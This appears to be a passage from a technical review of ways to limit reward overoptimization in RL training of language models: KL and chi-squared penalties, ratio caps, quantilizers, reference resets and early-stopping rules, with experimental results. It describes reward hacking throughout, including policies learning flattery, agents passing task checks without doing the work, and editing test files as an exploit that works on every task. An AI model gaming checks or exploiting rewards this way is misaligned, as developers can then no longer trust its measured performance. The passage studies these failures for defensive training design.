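Under a KL limit of 10 nats, a policy can use a response pattern every time only if the reference produces it at least once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in the training data stay silent that often, so the policy was probably further from human behavior than from Mixtral. The experiment supports their account of how a policy exploits an imitation, but it doesn't test the theorem. Silence is a simple pattern, but its simplicity doesn't come from maximizing reward. The evidence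 also comes from only six trained agents; Cohen and colleagues discarded a seventh that had learned too little.

One proposal is to replace the imitation of people with a pessimistic one. It keeps every explanation of people's behavior that is still reasonably plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. If people would never take an action under one of these explanations, the pessimistic imitation gives that action zero probability.

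With high probability, the true explanation is among those kept. When it is, the imitation never gives an action more probability than the people would, so a KL limit measured from the imitation is at least as strict as the same limit measured from the people.

The pessimistic imitation gives each action the lowest probability that any of the explanations assigns to it, so its probabilities may add up to less than one. Suppose one explanation gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The lowest values are 0.6 and 0.1, and in the remaining 30% of cases the system asks a human what to do. Earlier work by Cohen and others shows that these requests become rare over time, but a developer still needs people available to answer them. Computing the pessimistic imitation exactly is also infeasible, and nobody has yet trained a language model this way. Cohen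 and colleagues suggest an ensemble of models as a possible approximation, but hesitate to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible.

### Capping the largest probability ratio

Capping the probability ratio at N gives a guarantee that holds for any proxy. As with best-of-n, no category of responses can become more than N times as probable, so the average of any non-negative measure of harm rises at most N-fold.

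*New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers, which have this property. Like the threshold method described earlier, a quantilizer samples from a top share of the reference's actions, such as the best 10% by proxy reward. *explained simply quantilizers*, a LessWrong post, adds that only a quantilizer achieves the best result while respecting such a limit for every possible true goal.

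A cap on the probability ratio at each step is much weaker for agents that act repeatedly. If each of 21 steps may multiply a probability by e, a whole sequence can become e²¹, or 1.3 billion, times as probable. Capping the ratio for whole sequences avoids this but is very restrictive. A policy with a KL of 20 nats must make some responses at least 485 million times as probable, because the KL is the average log ratio and the largest log ratio can't be below the average. A small ratio cap therefore also forces the KL to be small.

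Capping the ratio also doesn't make the proxy more accurate. Selecting only responses that score above a threshold on the proxy limits the ratio, but Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy's error is independent of true utility and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the selected responses' average utility returns to the reference's level as the threshold rises. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point about KL limits, which it calls a last-resort hedge, and argues for correcting the reward instead.

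Total variation distance, which measures how much probability moves from some responses to others, is a less strict alternative to KL. Under a cap of 1%, a policy could give a response 1% of the time even if the reference never gives it. Cohen and colleagues show that the optimal policy under such a cap raises the probability only of actions that maximize reward, which are the dangerous ones if the reward is wrong.

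### Chi-squared limits

A limit on chi-squared divergence (χ²) falls between a limit on KL and a cap on the probability ratio in strictness. KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio over the trained policy's responses, while χ² averages the ratio itself, minus 1. A response that has become 1,000 times as probable counts as 999 in the χ² average and 6.9 in the KL average.

The Rényi family described earlier includes KL at order 1, ln(1 + χ²) at order 2, and the logarithm of the largest ratio at infinite order. The next table sets each to 1 nat and shows how common a rare response can become.

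| Probability under the reference | KL at most 1 nat | χ² at most 1.72 | Ratio at most 2.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 22% | 4.2% | 0.27% |
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 0.13% | 2.7 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 5.9% | 41 in a million | 2.7 in a billion |

Chi-squared limits also change the optimal policy. Zhang and colleagues show that this policy weights each response by how far its reward exceeds a threshold, rather than by exp(reward/β), and gives zero probability to responses below the threshold.

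In the three-response example, the vague, helpful and flattering responses had proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and reference probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%. With the threshold at 0, the chi-squared optimum gives the helpful response 93% of the time and the flattering one 7%. Its χ² is 1.72 and its KL is 0.95 nats. The KL-penalized optimum with the same KL, at β = 0.65, gives the flattering response 29% of the time. The average gold reward is 0.86 under the chi-squared limit and 0.24 under the KL penalty. The chi-squared limit does better here because the flattering response, which the proxy overrates, is rare under the reference model. If it were common, neither limit would offer much protection.

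*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) explains why chi-squared divergence suits the premise that the proxy is accurate near the reference. A reward model is trained on responses sampled from the reference, so its average error on those responses is small. How large its error becomes on the trained policy's responses depends on a *coverage coefficient*, which is the ratio of the trained policy's probability to the reference's, averaged over the trained policy's responses. This coefficient equals 1 + χ².

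*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves the inequality behind this: the average error under the trained policy is at most √(1 + χ²) times the root-mean-square error under the reference policy. Suppose the reward model is correct except that it overrates one in a billion of the reference policy's responses by 1,000 points, which gives a root-mean-square error of 0.03 points. Capping χ² at 1.72 limits the average error under the trained policy to about 0.05 points, while capping KL at 1 nat allows it to reach 59.

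Huang and colleagues turn this into a training method by changing one line of DPO. Their method adds the probability ratio itself to the logarithm of the ratio that DPO uses. This penalizes both chi-squared and KL divergence, and the KL part keeps any response's probability from reaching zero. If rewards range from 0 to R, the optimal policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of about 1 + R/β, compared with up to exp(R/β) under KL alone. At R = 1 and β = 0.1, these factors are 11 and 22,026, although the same β isn't equally strict under the two penalties.

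With enough preference data, the method provably trains a policy that comes close to any policy the data cover well. The amount of data needed depends on how well the data cover that one policy, whereas for DPO it can depend on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. The proof assumes that the model can represent the optimal policy and that annotators' choices follow the usual preference formula. The bound contains a factor of e^(2R), which is about 22,000 for R = 5, and the best β depends on quantities that the developer doesn't know. The guarantee covers only errors from having too little data, so if annotators consistently prefer flattery, the model will still learn to flatter.

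Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, allow for a proxy that would be wrong even with unlimited data. They assume only that proxy and gold rewards have a correlation of r over the reference's outputs. Measured in standard deviations under the reference,

gold gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r

This is because the proxy reward equals r times the gold reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the gold reward. The new policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √χ², so any proxy gain beyond √(1 − r²) × √χ² must come from the gold reward.

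Best-of-n with normally distributed proxy rewards gives an example, since its χ² is n²/(2n − 1) − 1.

| n | √χ² | Proxy gain | Guaranteed gold gain, r = 0.8 | Guaranteed gold gain, r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.13 | 1.03 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 2.69 | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.97 |
| 64 | 5.59 | 2.34 | None | 0.63 |

The guaranteed gain rises and then falls as selection becomes stronger, and a more accurate proxy allows more selection before the gain falls. This is a lower bound, so the real gain may be much higher. A developer can calculate the bound from the proxy reward, χ² and an estimate of r, without scoring the trained policy's outputs with the gold reward.

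In experiments, the chi-squared penalty outperformed the KL penalty by less than the theory might suggest. Laidlaw and colleagues trained language models against a small reward model and used a larger one as the gold reward. The reference model scored 16.37, and training without a limit reduced this to 9.16. Over five runs each, the best KL penalty reached a median of 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.94. This gap of 0.13 is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27, though the chi-squared runs were more consistent.

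In simulated control tasks run by Laidlaw and colleagues, the choice of what the penalty compares mattered more than the choice between KL and chi-squared. In one task, a policy gave insulin to diabetic patients, and the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Doses slightly smaller than the reference policy's differed little at each step but eventually produced dangerous glucose levels. With either KL or chi-squared, penalizing differences between doses did not improve on the reference policy, while penalizing differences in the resulting situations and actions reduced the loss by about a third. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

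Zhang and colleagues tested penalties stricter than KL divergence on language models trained with heavy-tailed rewards. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against a smaller reward model and raised the size of its scores to powers of up to 10, which keeps their order but makes extreme scores far larger. Gold reward rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but it usually rose and leveled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10.

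The same contrast appeared in a second test without artificial scores, in which a policy searched for meaningless token sequences that a reward model overrates. That test fed the tokens directly to the reward model without the prompt, so it was easier to exploit than an ordinary training setup. In both tests, every penalty had a coefficient of 1. Because Rényi divergence at orders above 1 is never smaller than KL, the stricter penalties were also stronger overall. A comparison with a larger KL coefficient would show how much of the benefit comes from penalizing large ratios rather than from a stronger penalty.

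## What KL penalties cost in capability

A KL penalty that stops a policy from exploiting a reward can also stop it from learning. Exploitation is less of a risk when the reward comes from a reliable checker, and many recent recipes for training reasoning models weaken the penalty or drop it. How much the penalty limits learning depends mainly on its coefficient β and on how far the policy has to move to solve the problems.

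### The price of an improbable solution

Suppose a problem has one correct solution, which the reference policy writes with probability 0.0001. The solution earns a reward of 1, and every other response earns 0. A policy that always writes the solution has a KL of ln(1/0.0001) = 9.21 nats, so its penalized reward is 1 − 9.21β. A policy identical to the reference has an expected reward of 0.0001 and no penalty. The two penalized rewards are equal at β = 0.9999/9.21 = 0.109. Above that value, always writing the correct solution gives a lower penalized reward than staying at the reference policy.

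The policy can also move part of the way toward the correct solution. At the penalized optimum, the odds of that solution are exp(1/β) times their original value.

| β | Penalized reward if the policy always writes the solution | Increase in odds at the optimum | Probability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −1.76 | 28-fold | 0.28% |
| 0.2 | −0.84 | 148-fold | 1.5% |
| 0.109 | 0.00 | about 10,000-fold | about 50% |
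| 0.1 | 0.08 | 22,000-fold | 69% |
| 0.05 | 0.54 | 485-million-fold | over 99.9% |

The penalty also slows progress toward the optimum. Its gradient is zero at the reference policy and grows as the policy moves away. At β = 0.1, once the solution's probability has risen from 0.01% to 1%, the penalty cancels 46% of the reward gradient that would raise it further.

Training can use a stronger KL penalty on easier problems and still reach a high pass rate. If the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time, the optimal policy reaches a 90% pass rate at any β up to 0.28. The limit falls to 0.15 if the reference model solves it 1% of the time, and to 0.088 if it solves it once in 10,000 attempts. A strong penalty therefore reduces capability most on hard problems, where RL could otherwise improve the pass rate most.

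By this calculation, a β of 0.001 should hardly matter, since moving to the one-in-10,000 solution would reduce the reward by only 0.009 points. But a policy that learns to reason at length usually diverges from the reference much more than the minimum. If its reasoning differs from the reference by 0.02 nats per token over 10,000 tokens, the KL is 200 nats, only part of which the policy could avoid by changing its wording. The penalty is then 0.2 points at β = 0.001, and at β = 0.005 it cancels the whole reward.

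GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward when rewards vary little, as when successes are rare. If one response in 16 is correct, the effective penalty per nat is about a quarter of β.

### Recipes that drop the penalty

*DAPO* omits the KL penalty, arguing that it is unnecessary because a model diverges a lot from its starting point as it learns to write long reasoning. This divergence doesn't show that limiting it would reduce accuracy. The recipe brought Qwen2.5-32B to 50% on AIME 2024, compared with 30% for basic GRPO. A step-by-step breakdown attributes the gain to changes in clipping, sampling, loss weighting and the treatment of overlong responses. Removing the KL penalty isn't one of the steps, so the breakdown doesn't estimate the effect of removing it.

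Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), who introduced Dr. GRPO in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, see no need for a KL penalty when a rule-based checker supplies the reward. They point out that the penalty is meant to keep training where a learned reward model is accurate, whereas a rule-based checker stays accurate as the policy moves. They add that dropping the penalty may improve performance, citing another paper, and set β to zero throughout their own work. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached 43.3% on AIME 2024, so a run can succeed without the penalty, but this result doesn't show how the same run would have done with it.

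One certain benefit of dropping the penalty is that the trainer no longer has to keep a reference model in memory and run it on every response.

The argument about checkers depends on the task. Comparing an integer with a known answer leaves little room for error, but tests for agents can be much weaker. *TMax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, began with 14,601 machine-generated tasks. A language model that reviewed them judged that 76% had checks an agent could pass without finishing the task, and that another 11% gave away the answer. The researchers had the model repair most of the faulty tasks and discarded the rest. Training on the repaired set instead of the original raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench Lite from 59.8% to 65.6%. The final recipe has no KL penalty, so its protection against exploits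 comes largely from better checks.

Other developers have also dropped the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues name GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as recent models whose recipes omit it for rule-based rewards. According to Lambert, GLM-5's developers removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", and the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference policy. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, follows DAPO in removing the penalty and also adopts its sampling and loss changes. The success of a whole recipe doesn't show what removing the penalty contributed. DeepSeek-V3.2's developers instead set the penalty's strength by domain, and they report that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics.

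### What the ablations found

Three studies come closer to measuring how much the penalty reduces capability, because they compared runs with and without it in otherwise matched setups. *AGPO* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with a variant of GRPO. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) removed the penalty from ordinary GRPO and from methods that also reward qualities other than correctness. *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (2026) trained agents that answer questions by searching, and ran every version for 300 steps.

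| Study | Average over | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AGPO* | 5 mathematics benchmarks | 43.7% | 43.0% (β = 0.0005), 42.5% (β = 0.001) |
| *Self-Aligned Reward*, ordinary GRPO | 5 benchmarks | 54.0% | 53.4% |
| *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* | 7 question-answering benchmarks | 38.8% | 39.8% |

In the mathematics study, accuracy fell on all five benchmarks each time β rose. The agreement between benchmarks is weaker evidence than it looks, because all five scores for each β come from the same trained model, and one lucky run could raise them all. The average share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell only from 77.4% to 77.0%, so the penalty seems to have made the model less reliable without much changing which problems it could solve. The method works mainly by making wrong answers less probable, and according to the paper, such training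 depends less on KL constraints than GRPO and PPO do. The results may therefore not transfer to those two methods.

In *Self-Aligned Reward*, removing the KL penalty from ordinary GRPO raised accuracy on four of the five benchmarks, by up to 2.1 points, and made responses about 2% longer. The paper's own method adds a second reward that isn't directly tied to accuracy. Removing the penalty from that method made responses shorter and less accurate. The paper attributes the difference to which reward dominates in each case. A looser limit lets the policy optimize the dominant reward further, which improves accuracy only if that reward depends on correctness.

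The penalty helped the search agents, and it helped more when the trainers applied it selectively, according to how much a token's probability had changed since sampling. Selective application raised the average to 41.7%. The benefit of a penalty can therefore depend on where it acts as well as on its strength. In the experiments described earlier, Shah and colleagues compared two ways of putting the same penalty into the update. The differences on mathematics were larger than any that these three studies found between using a penalty and using none.

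Lambert reports that during the development of *TMax*, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team set β to zero. He gives no figures for either effect.

The measured capability losses are about one percentage point at small β, though one of the three studies found a gain instead. These losses are much smaller than those in the worked example at β = 0.2. That fits the arithmetic, but it also means that none of the studies tested a penalty strong enough to prevent the model from reaching improbable solutions.

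### What reference resets give back

Replacing the reference with the current policy reduces the KL penalty on solutions that training has already made more probable. In the earlier example of a one-in-10,000 solution, with β = 0.2, training against a fixed reference raises the solution's probability only to 1.5%. If the trainer then resets the reference and trains to the new optimum, the probability rises to 69%, and repeating this raises it to 99.7%. With resets, the penalty therefore delays a solution that it would otherwise have blocked. The same is true of an exploit that starts at one in 10,000 and earns the same reward.

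DeepSeek-AI reset the reference during R1-Zero's training, and *ProRL*, a 2025 recipe for long RL runs on reasoning problems, also combines a KL penalty with resets. The strongest controlled evidence for resets is still the summarization experiment with a learned reward described earlier. Ackermann and colleagues attribute its gains to resets moving the policy to regions where the reward model is more accurate. An exact checker is equally accurate everywhere, so this explanation gives no reason to expect the same benefit in mathematics. The main argument for resets there is that they lower the KL penalty on improbable solutions.

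### When a penalty preserves cheating

A KL penalty can also lower accuracy by preserving exploits that training would otherwise have removed. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) demonstrated this in *Wrong the Same Way* with a transformer of about 100,000 parameters, small enough to compute the probability of every response exactly. The model answered 64 single-digit multiplication problems by choosing one of the 100 two-digit strings. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong string. In one version of the experiment each problem had its own wrong string, and in another all 64 shared the same one.

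In theory, penalized RL can't change the ratio of correct answers to accepted wrong ones. Both earn a reward of 1, so the optimum multiplies both probabilities by exp(1/β) before rescaling. Suppose the reference gives the correct answer 44% of the time, the accepted wrong answer 6% and rejected answers 50%. At β = 0.3, the optimum is 85%, 12% and 3%. As β shrinks, it approaches 88%, 12% and 0%. Accuracy can't exceed 88% at any β, because 12% of the reference's accepted answers are wrong.

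Actual training departs from this formula because the same weights produce the answers to every problem. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts "37" on only one of 64 problems. On the other 63, "37" gets no reward, so training lowers its probability there and, through the shared weights, on the first problem too. If the checker accepts "37" on every problem, training on all 64 raises its probability.

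The experimental results matched this account. Before RL, the wrong strings made up 12.8% of accepted answers on the average problem. When each problem had its own wrong string, training without a penalty cut that share to 2.5%, and accuracy reached 97%. When all problems had the same wrong string, the share ended at 16% on average, ranging from 2% to 56% across ten runs, and accuracy was 84%. With a common wrong string and triple the learning rate, the share rose 60 percentage points from its starting value. As a check, Li and colleagues gave every problem its own copy of the model so that problems could not influence each other. The number of problems sharing a wrong string then made almost no difference.

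In the version with separate wrong strings, a KL penalty with β raised to 0.3 returned the share of wrong answers to its starting level but cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Because about 13% of accepted answers were wrong, accuracy could not have exceeded about 87%. The further loss of 5 points or so came from answers that the checker rejected, which the penalty also kept more probable.

The penalty pulls the mix of honest and cheating solutions toward the starting model's mix. That helps only if the starting mix is better than the one training would reach without a penalty. Here, going back from 2.5% cheating to 13% was a loss, but going back from the roughly 73% that a common wrong string reached at the higher learning rate would be a large gain. Li and colleagues ran their KL experiments only at the lower learning rate, where training barely amplified that string, so they measured the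 harm, but the benefit remains a prediction of the theory.

In programming, a faulty test in a single task resembles a separate wrong string, while editing the test file is an exploit that works on every task. Li and colleagues suggest that this difference could explain why some studies find that RL amplifies cheating and others don't, but they haven't tested this on real language models. Their exploits also came from contaminated training data, and a β of 0.3 is hundreds of times the values in the mathematics ablation. The result therefore shows that a KL penalty can reduce capability, but it doesn't show how large the reduction is in practice.

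Repairing the checker avoids this trade-off. In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave the model both kinds of exploit and compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted wrong answers. Accuracy after training was 98.7% when they removed the exploit common to all problems and 90.9% when they removed the exploits that differed between problems. At the higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points. A developer with limited time should therefore look first for wrong answers that the checker accepts on every problem.

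### Keeping earlier abilities

Developers also use KL penalties to preserve what a model could do before RL. In OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, RLHF lowered scores on public language benchmarks, a loss that came to be called the alignment tax. The training already included a KL penalty, but at the strength OpenAI used, it did not prevent the loss. According to Lambert, OpenAI's remedy was to mix next-word prediction on pretraining text into the RL updates.

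More recent work suggests that RL preserves earlier abilities fairly well on its own. *RL's Razor*, the study by Shenfeld and colleagues that linked forgetting to KL(q‖p), found that RL forgets less than supervised training that reaches the same performance on a new task, because RL tends to reach a solution close to the starting model. The paper traced the whole difference to RL's use of the model's own responses.

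A model can learn a task with less KL divergence from the reference model when it trains on its own successful responses than when it trains on someone else's. Suppose the reference model solves a new task 20% of the time. RL can make the model succeed every time by favoring the successful responses the reference already writes, which gives a KL of only ln 5 ≈ 1.6 nats. If developers instead train the model on someone else's solutions, in a style the reference would use once in 10,000 responses, the KL is at least ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2 nats.

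Lambert gives an example from Chu and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to navigate streets using directions such as "north" and tested it with directions such as "left". RL raised accuracy on the test from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised training reduced it to 1.3%.

The link between KL and forgetting is a reason to measure KL, but it doesn't show that a penalty prevents forgetting. *RL's Razor* measured KL(q‖p), whereas the usual penalty uses KL(p‖q), which penalizes the loss of old behavior only lightly. A direct test would be to train the same model at several values of β and compare how well each version performs the new skill and the old ones.

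*TMax* provides some evidence that RL without a KL penalty need not damage related skills. After training only on terminal tasks, its 9-billion-parameter model scored 93.3% on AIME 2024 and 2025 with access to a terminal, up from 72.2% with the same tools before training. The researchers noticed that it had learned to use the terminal for geometry problems. Mathematics with tools is close to the training task, so this result is weak evidence about the effect on abilities such as conversation or translation.

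### Stability in long runs

The clearest benefit of a small KL penalty under verifiable rewards is that it can prevent training from collapsing. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) trained models to answer questions about space and distance. Training easily collapsed without a KL penalty, but a β of 0.0001 prevented this. At that strength, even a KL of 200 nats lowers the reward by only 0.02 points, so the penalty rules out almost no useful solutions. It probably works by resisting the extreme changes that accompany a collapse. The paper suggests that the need for a penalty may be specific to this kind of problem.

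In the mathematics study whose results favored β = 0, performance declined when training without a penalty continued for hundreds of updates. A short ablation can therefore miss a benefit of the penalty that appears only later.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO collapsed without its KL term when the only reward came at the end of a task. The models were trained from scratch, with no reference policy, and the KL term measured drift from the policy that had generated the current batch. The result supports limiting drift between one batch and the next, but it isn't evidence for penalizing drift from a reference policy.

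Short-range drift is also the main concern in training agents. Lambert explains that an agent's response can run to more than 20 turns, that the policy may change before the response is finished, and that the generation software can assign slightly different probabilities than the training software does. In *TMax*, instability grew when agents took more than 10 turns and was absent when they took fewer than 5. The recipe excludes tokens from the update when their probabilities in the two programs differ too much, which limits the mismatch without forcing the model to stay close to its starting point.

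Even so, runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. The team reduced the problem by using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer and larger groups of responses per task. A more reliable computing environment could by itself allow smooth training to 1,000 steps instead of a collapse at 300. A developer whose run collapses should check for such faults before strengthening the KL penalty, since a penalty may hide the fault and slow the model's learning.

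## Early stopping and limits on RL steps

A developer can also leave the reward unchanged and limit how long the policy trains against it. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty acted much like early stopping, so ending a run at the right moment protected gold reward about as well. Choosing that moment is hard. Developers can stop when a held-out quality score peaks, when the KL divergence reaches a budget, or after a fixed number of RL steps.

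### Stopping when a held-out score peaks

The most direct rule is to score checkpoints with a measure that training never uses, and to stop when that score starts to fall. Noise makes the peak hard to identify. Suppose a developer compares each checkpoint with the starting model on 200 prompts, and the true win rate is near 50% and rises by 1 point between checkpoints. Each measured win rate has a standard error of 3.5 points, so the difference between two has a standard error of 5 points. The measured score then falls 42% of the time even though the model has improved, and a rule that stops at the first decline will probably end the run within two or three evaluations. With 5,000 prompts, false declines still occur 16% of the time. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint removes some of this noise. Training past the apparent peak, saving the checkpoints and choosing among them afterward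 is safer, but takes extra computation.

Large evaluations are practical when a checker scores the responses. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) measured the pass rate every 100 steps on 1,000 held-out prompts, with 16 attempts at each. With 16,000 attempts, the standard error from sampling responses is at most 0.4 percentage points. But if the same checker supplies the training reward, the held-out pass rate is still proxy reward, and it won't fall when the policy learns to exploit the checker.

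The held-out score has to reflect the damage training causes. A second reward model fitted to similar preferences may share the first one's flaws. OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update did not measure flattery.

Which checkpoint is best can also depend on the measure. According to Lambert, the developers of Olmo 3 chose to release a checkpoint with higher mathematics, code and reasoning scores over ones that did best on chat benchmarks judged by language models. He also quotes a 2023 report on Qwen models in which DPO improved human preference scores but lowered benchmark scores. When no checkpoint scores highest on both measures, the developer has to decide which measure matters more.

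### Stopping at a KL budget

To stop at a KL budget, the trainer has to measure the drift from the original model during the run. Runs with a penalty toward a fixed reference already do this on every batch, and other runs can do it at intervals.

How often to check depends on how fast the KL is growing. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, it grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If the budget is 10 nats and the KL is 8 nats at step 400, the policy will reach the budget at about step 447, and a trainer who next checks at step 500 will find a KL of about 12.5 nats. Trainers can avoid the overshoot by checking more often near the budget, or by using earlier readings to predict when the KL will reach it.

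This rule needs no gold scores during the run, but someone has to find a good budget beforehand, and a budget tuned on one algorithm may be wrong for another. A run can also stop too early because of harmless changes in style, or stay within its budget while a rare exploit becomes common.

### Why RL steps are a poor unit

A fixed number of steps is the easiest limit to apply, since the trainer only has to count them. However, the same number of steps can move the policy by different amounts.

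The square law follows if each step moves the policy about the same distance in a consistent direction. The distance d, the square root of the KL, then grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the KL grows with the square of that number. A run with a KL of 4 nats at step 100 would have 16 at step 200 and 64 at step 400. If successive steps went in unrelated directions, the KL would grow only in proportion to the number of steps.

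Combining the square law with the RL law for gold reward shows the cost of choosing the wrong number of steps.

| Steps relative to the best number | KL relative to the best value | Share of peak gold gain |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | One sixteenth | 60% |
| Half | One quarter | 85% |
| Twice | Four times | 61% |
| 2.7 times | 7.4 times | 0% |

Doubling the best number of steps loses 39% of the gain, while halving it loses 15%. A checkpoint within 10% of the best step count keeps over 99% of the gain, so about five evenly spaced evaluations before the gain peaks would be enough to find a good one. A developer with a limited number of human ratings should therefore use them for a few large evaluations instead of many small ones.

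The right step count changes with almost every training setting. If a higher learning rate moves the policy twice as far at each step, the same cap on steps allows four times the KL. Batch size matters because a smaller batch gives a noisier estimate of which direction to move. So does the share of questions whose responses all earn the same reward, because under GRPO these questions don't move the policy.

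Gao and colleagues point out that PPO's clipping, which limits each update, makes the KL from the initial policy grow much more slowly. It also seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, though they did not know why. In the first RL stage of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI set the clip ratio to 10, compared with the usual 0.2, so clipping would remove the incentive to raise a token's probability only after it had risen elevenfold on one batch. DeepSeek-AI found that lower values cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while higher values could make training unstable.

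KL is a better unit than steps for limiting RL training. Gao and colleagues found that their 6-billion-parameter policy had a lower KL than their 1.2-billion-parameter policy after the same number of steps, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both. A KL budget tuned on the smaller policy would therefore have suited the larger one, while a step limit would have stopped it too soon.

Collecting more preference data justifies only a small increase in RL steps. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If ten times as much data raises the budget from 6 to 8 nats, and KL grows with the square of the number of steps, the developer can train for only 15% more steps.

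The definition of a step varies. DeepSeek-AI counts each weight update as a step and makes 16 updates per round of sampling, so 400 steps take 25 rounds. A developer who copied the figure of 400 but made one update per round would sample and score fresh responses 400 times instead of 25.

### A stopping rule with a guarantee

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that requires only an upper limit on how much the proxy and the true reward disagree, so it needs no gold scores during training.

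They study small decision problems in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. They represent a policy as a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later actions counting for less. A reward function is a list of the same length, and multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the policy's average reward. Each reward function therefore has a direction, which is the change in behavior that raises the reward fastest. They measure the disagreement between two reward functions as the angle θ between their directions, ignoring changes that no policy could make. If the angle is zero, both reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

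Training first moves the policy straight along the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if θ is below 90°. Eventually the policy reaches a limit, such as an action's probability falling to zero, and has to change direction. The proxy reward then keeps rising, though more slowly, and the true reward may fall.

The rule comes from working out when a fall becomes possible. Let φ be the angle between the policy's current movement and the proxy's direction, and L the length of the proxy reward's list of numbers after removing changes that no policy could make. The proxy reward then rises by L cos φ per unit of distance. The true reward's direction is at most θ from the proxy's, so in the worst case it is φ + θ from the policy's movement. The true reward can fall only if φ + θ exceeds 90°, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. Training should therefore stop before the first move for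 which

proxy gain / distance moved < L sin θ

At the start, the policy moves in the proxy's direction and gains L per unit of distance. If θ is at most 30°, training should stop when this rate falls below half its starting value, since sin 30° = 0.5. If a more accurate proxy keeps θ to at most 10°, training can continue until the rate falls below 17% of its starting value. If θ could be as large as 60°, training should stop when the rate falls below 87% of its starting value.

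Karwowski and colleagues prove that the true reward cannot fall before this point, as long as it is within angle θ of the proxy. If the rate of proxy gain declines throughout the run, the rule also picks the checkpoint with the highest worst-case true reward. If the rate doesn't decline steadily, or if the estimate of θ is too high, training may stop sooner than necessary, but the guarantee still holds. If the estimate of θ is too low, the guarantee fails, and in the worst case the policy may lose as much true reward as it would with no stopping rule.

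Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on grid worlds, tree-shaped problems and random problems with up to 512 states, pairing each true reward with a series of increasingly different proxies. Without early stopping, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. With the rule, it never fell, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the problem. In the roughly four-fifths of experiments where the true reward would not have fallen anyway, stopping early could only lose reward. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. The researchers recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

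The tests also favored the rule, because the researchers had constructed both rewards and could calculate the angle between them. A developer would have to estimate that angle from expert judgments or from what is known about how accurately the reward model learns.

Applying the rule to a language model is harder still. The list describing a chatbot's behavior would need an entry for every possible response to every prompt. Sampling can approximate the distances, but Karwowski and colleagues warn that this may take a lot of computation and give noisy estimates. Replacing their distance with the square root of the KL would be easy, but the guarantee would no longer apply, and the rule might not work in practice either. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the curve of proxy reward against √KL bent early and then rose in a roughly straight line, even while gold reward fell. A rule that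 stops training when the proxy's slope drops could have stopped at the early bend or missed the decline in gold reward altogether.

### DeepSeek-R1's late preference rewards

DeepSeek used a step limit when it trained DeepSeek-R1, a production model. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Nature*, describes four stages: supervised training on sample reasoning, RL on reasoning, further supervised training, and a final RL stage to improve helpfulness and harmlessness. *DeepSeek-R1*, the longer account of the same work, reports that the final stage ran for 1,700 steps and used preference-based rewards only in the last 400. Rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic applied throughout the stage.

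DeepSeek-AI set the limit because it had seen the reward from its helpfulness reward model rise during training while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, declined. For tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek-AI says it relied on human annotation for supervised data and ran RL for only hundreds of steps. R1-Zero, by comparison, trained for 10,400 steps on rule-based rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the reasoning stage of the R1 recipe as running "until convergence".

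*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives another reason for adding the preference rewards late. It says they became feasible only after the earlier stages had established the model's reasoning skills. Both explanations could be true, but they lead to different advice. If the aim is to protect reasoning skills while they form, the preference phase has to start late but could run for longer. If the aim is to prevent reward hacking, the main thing to control is the phase's length.

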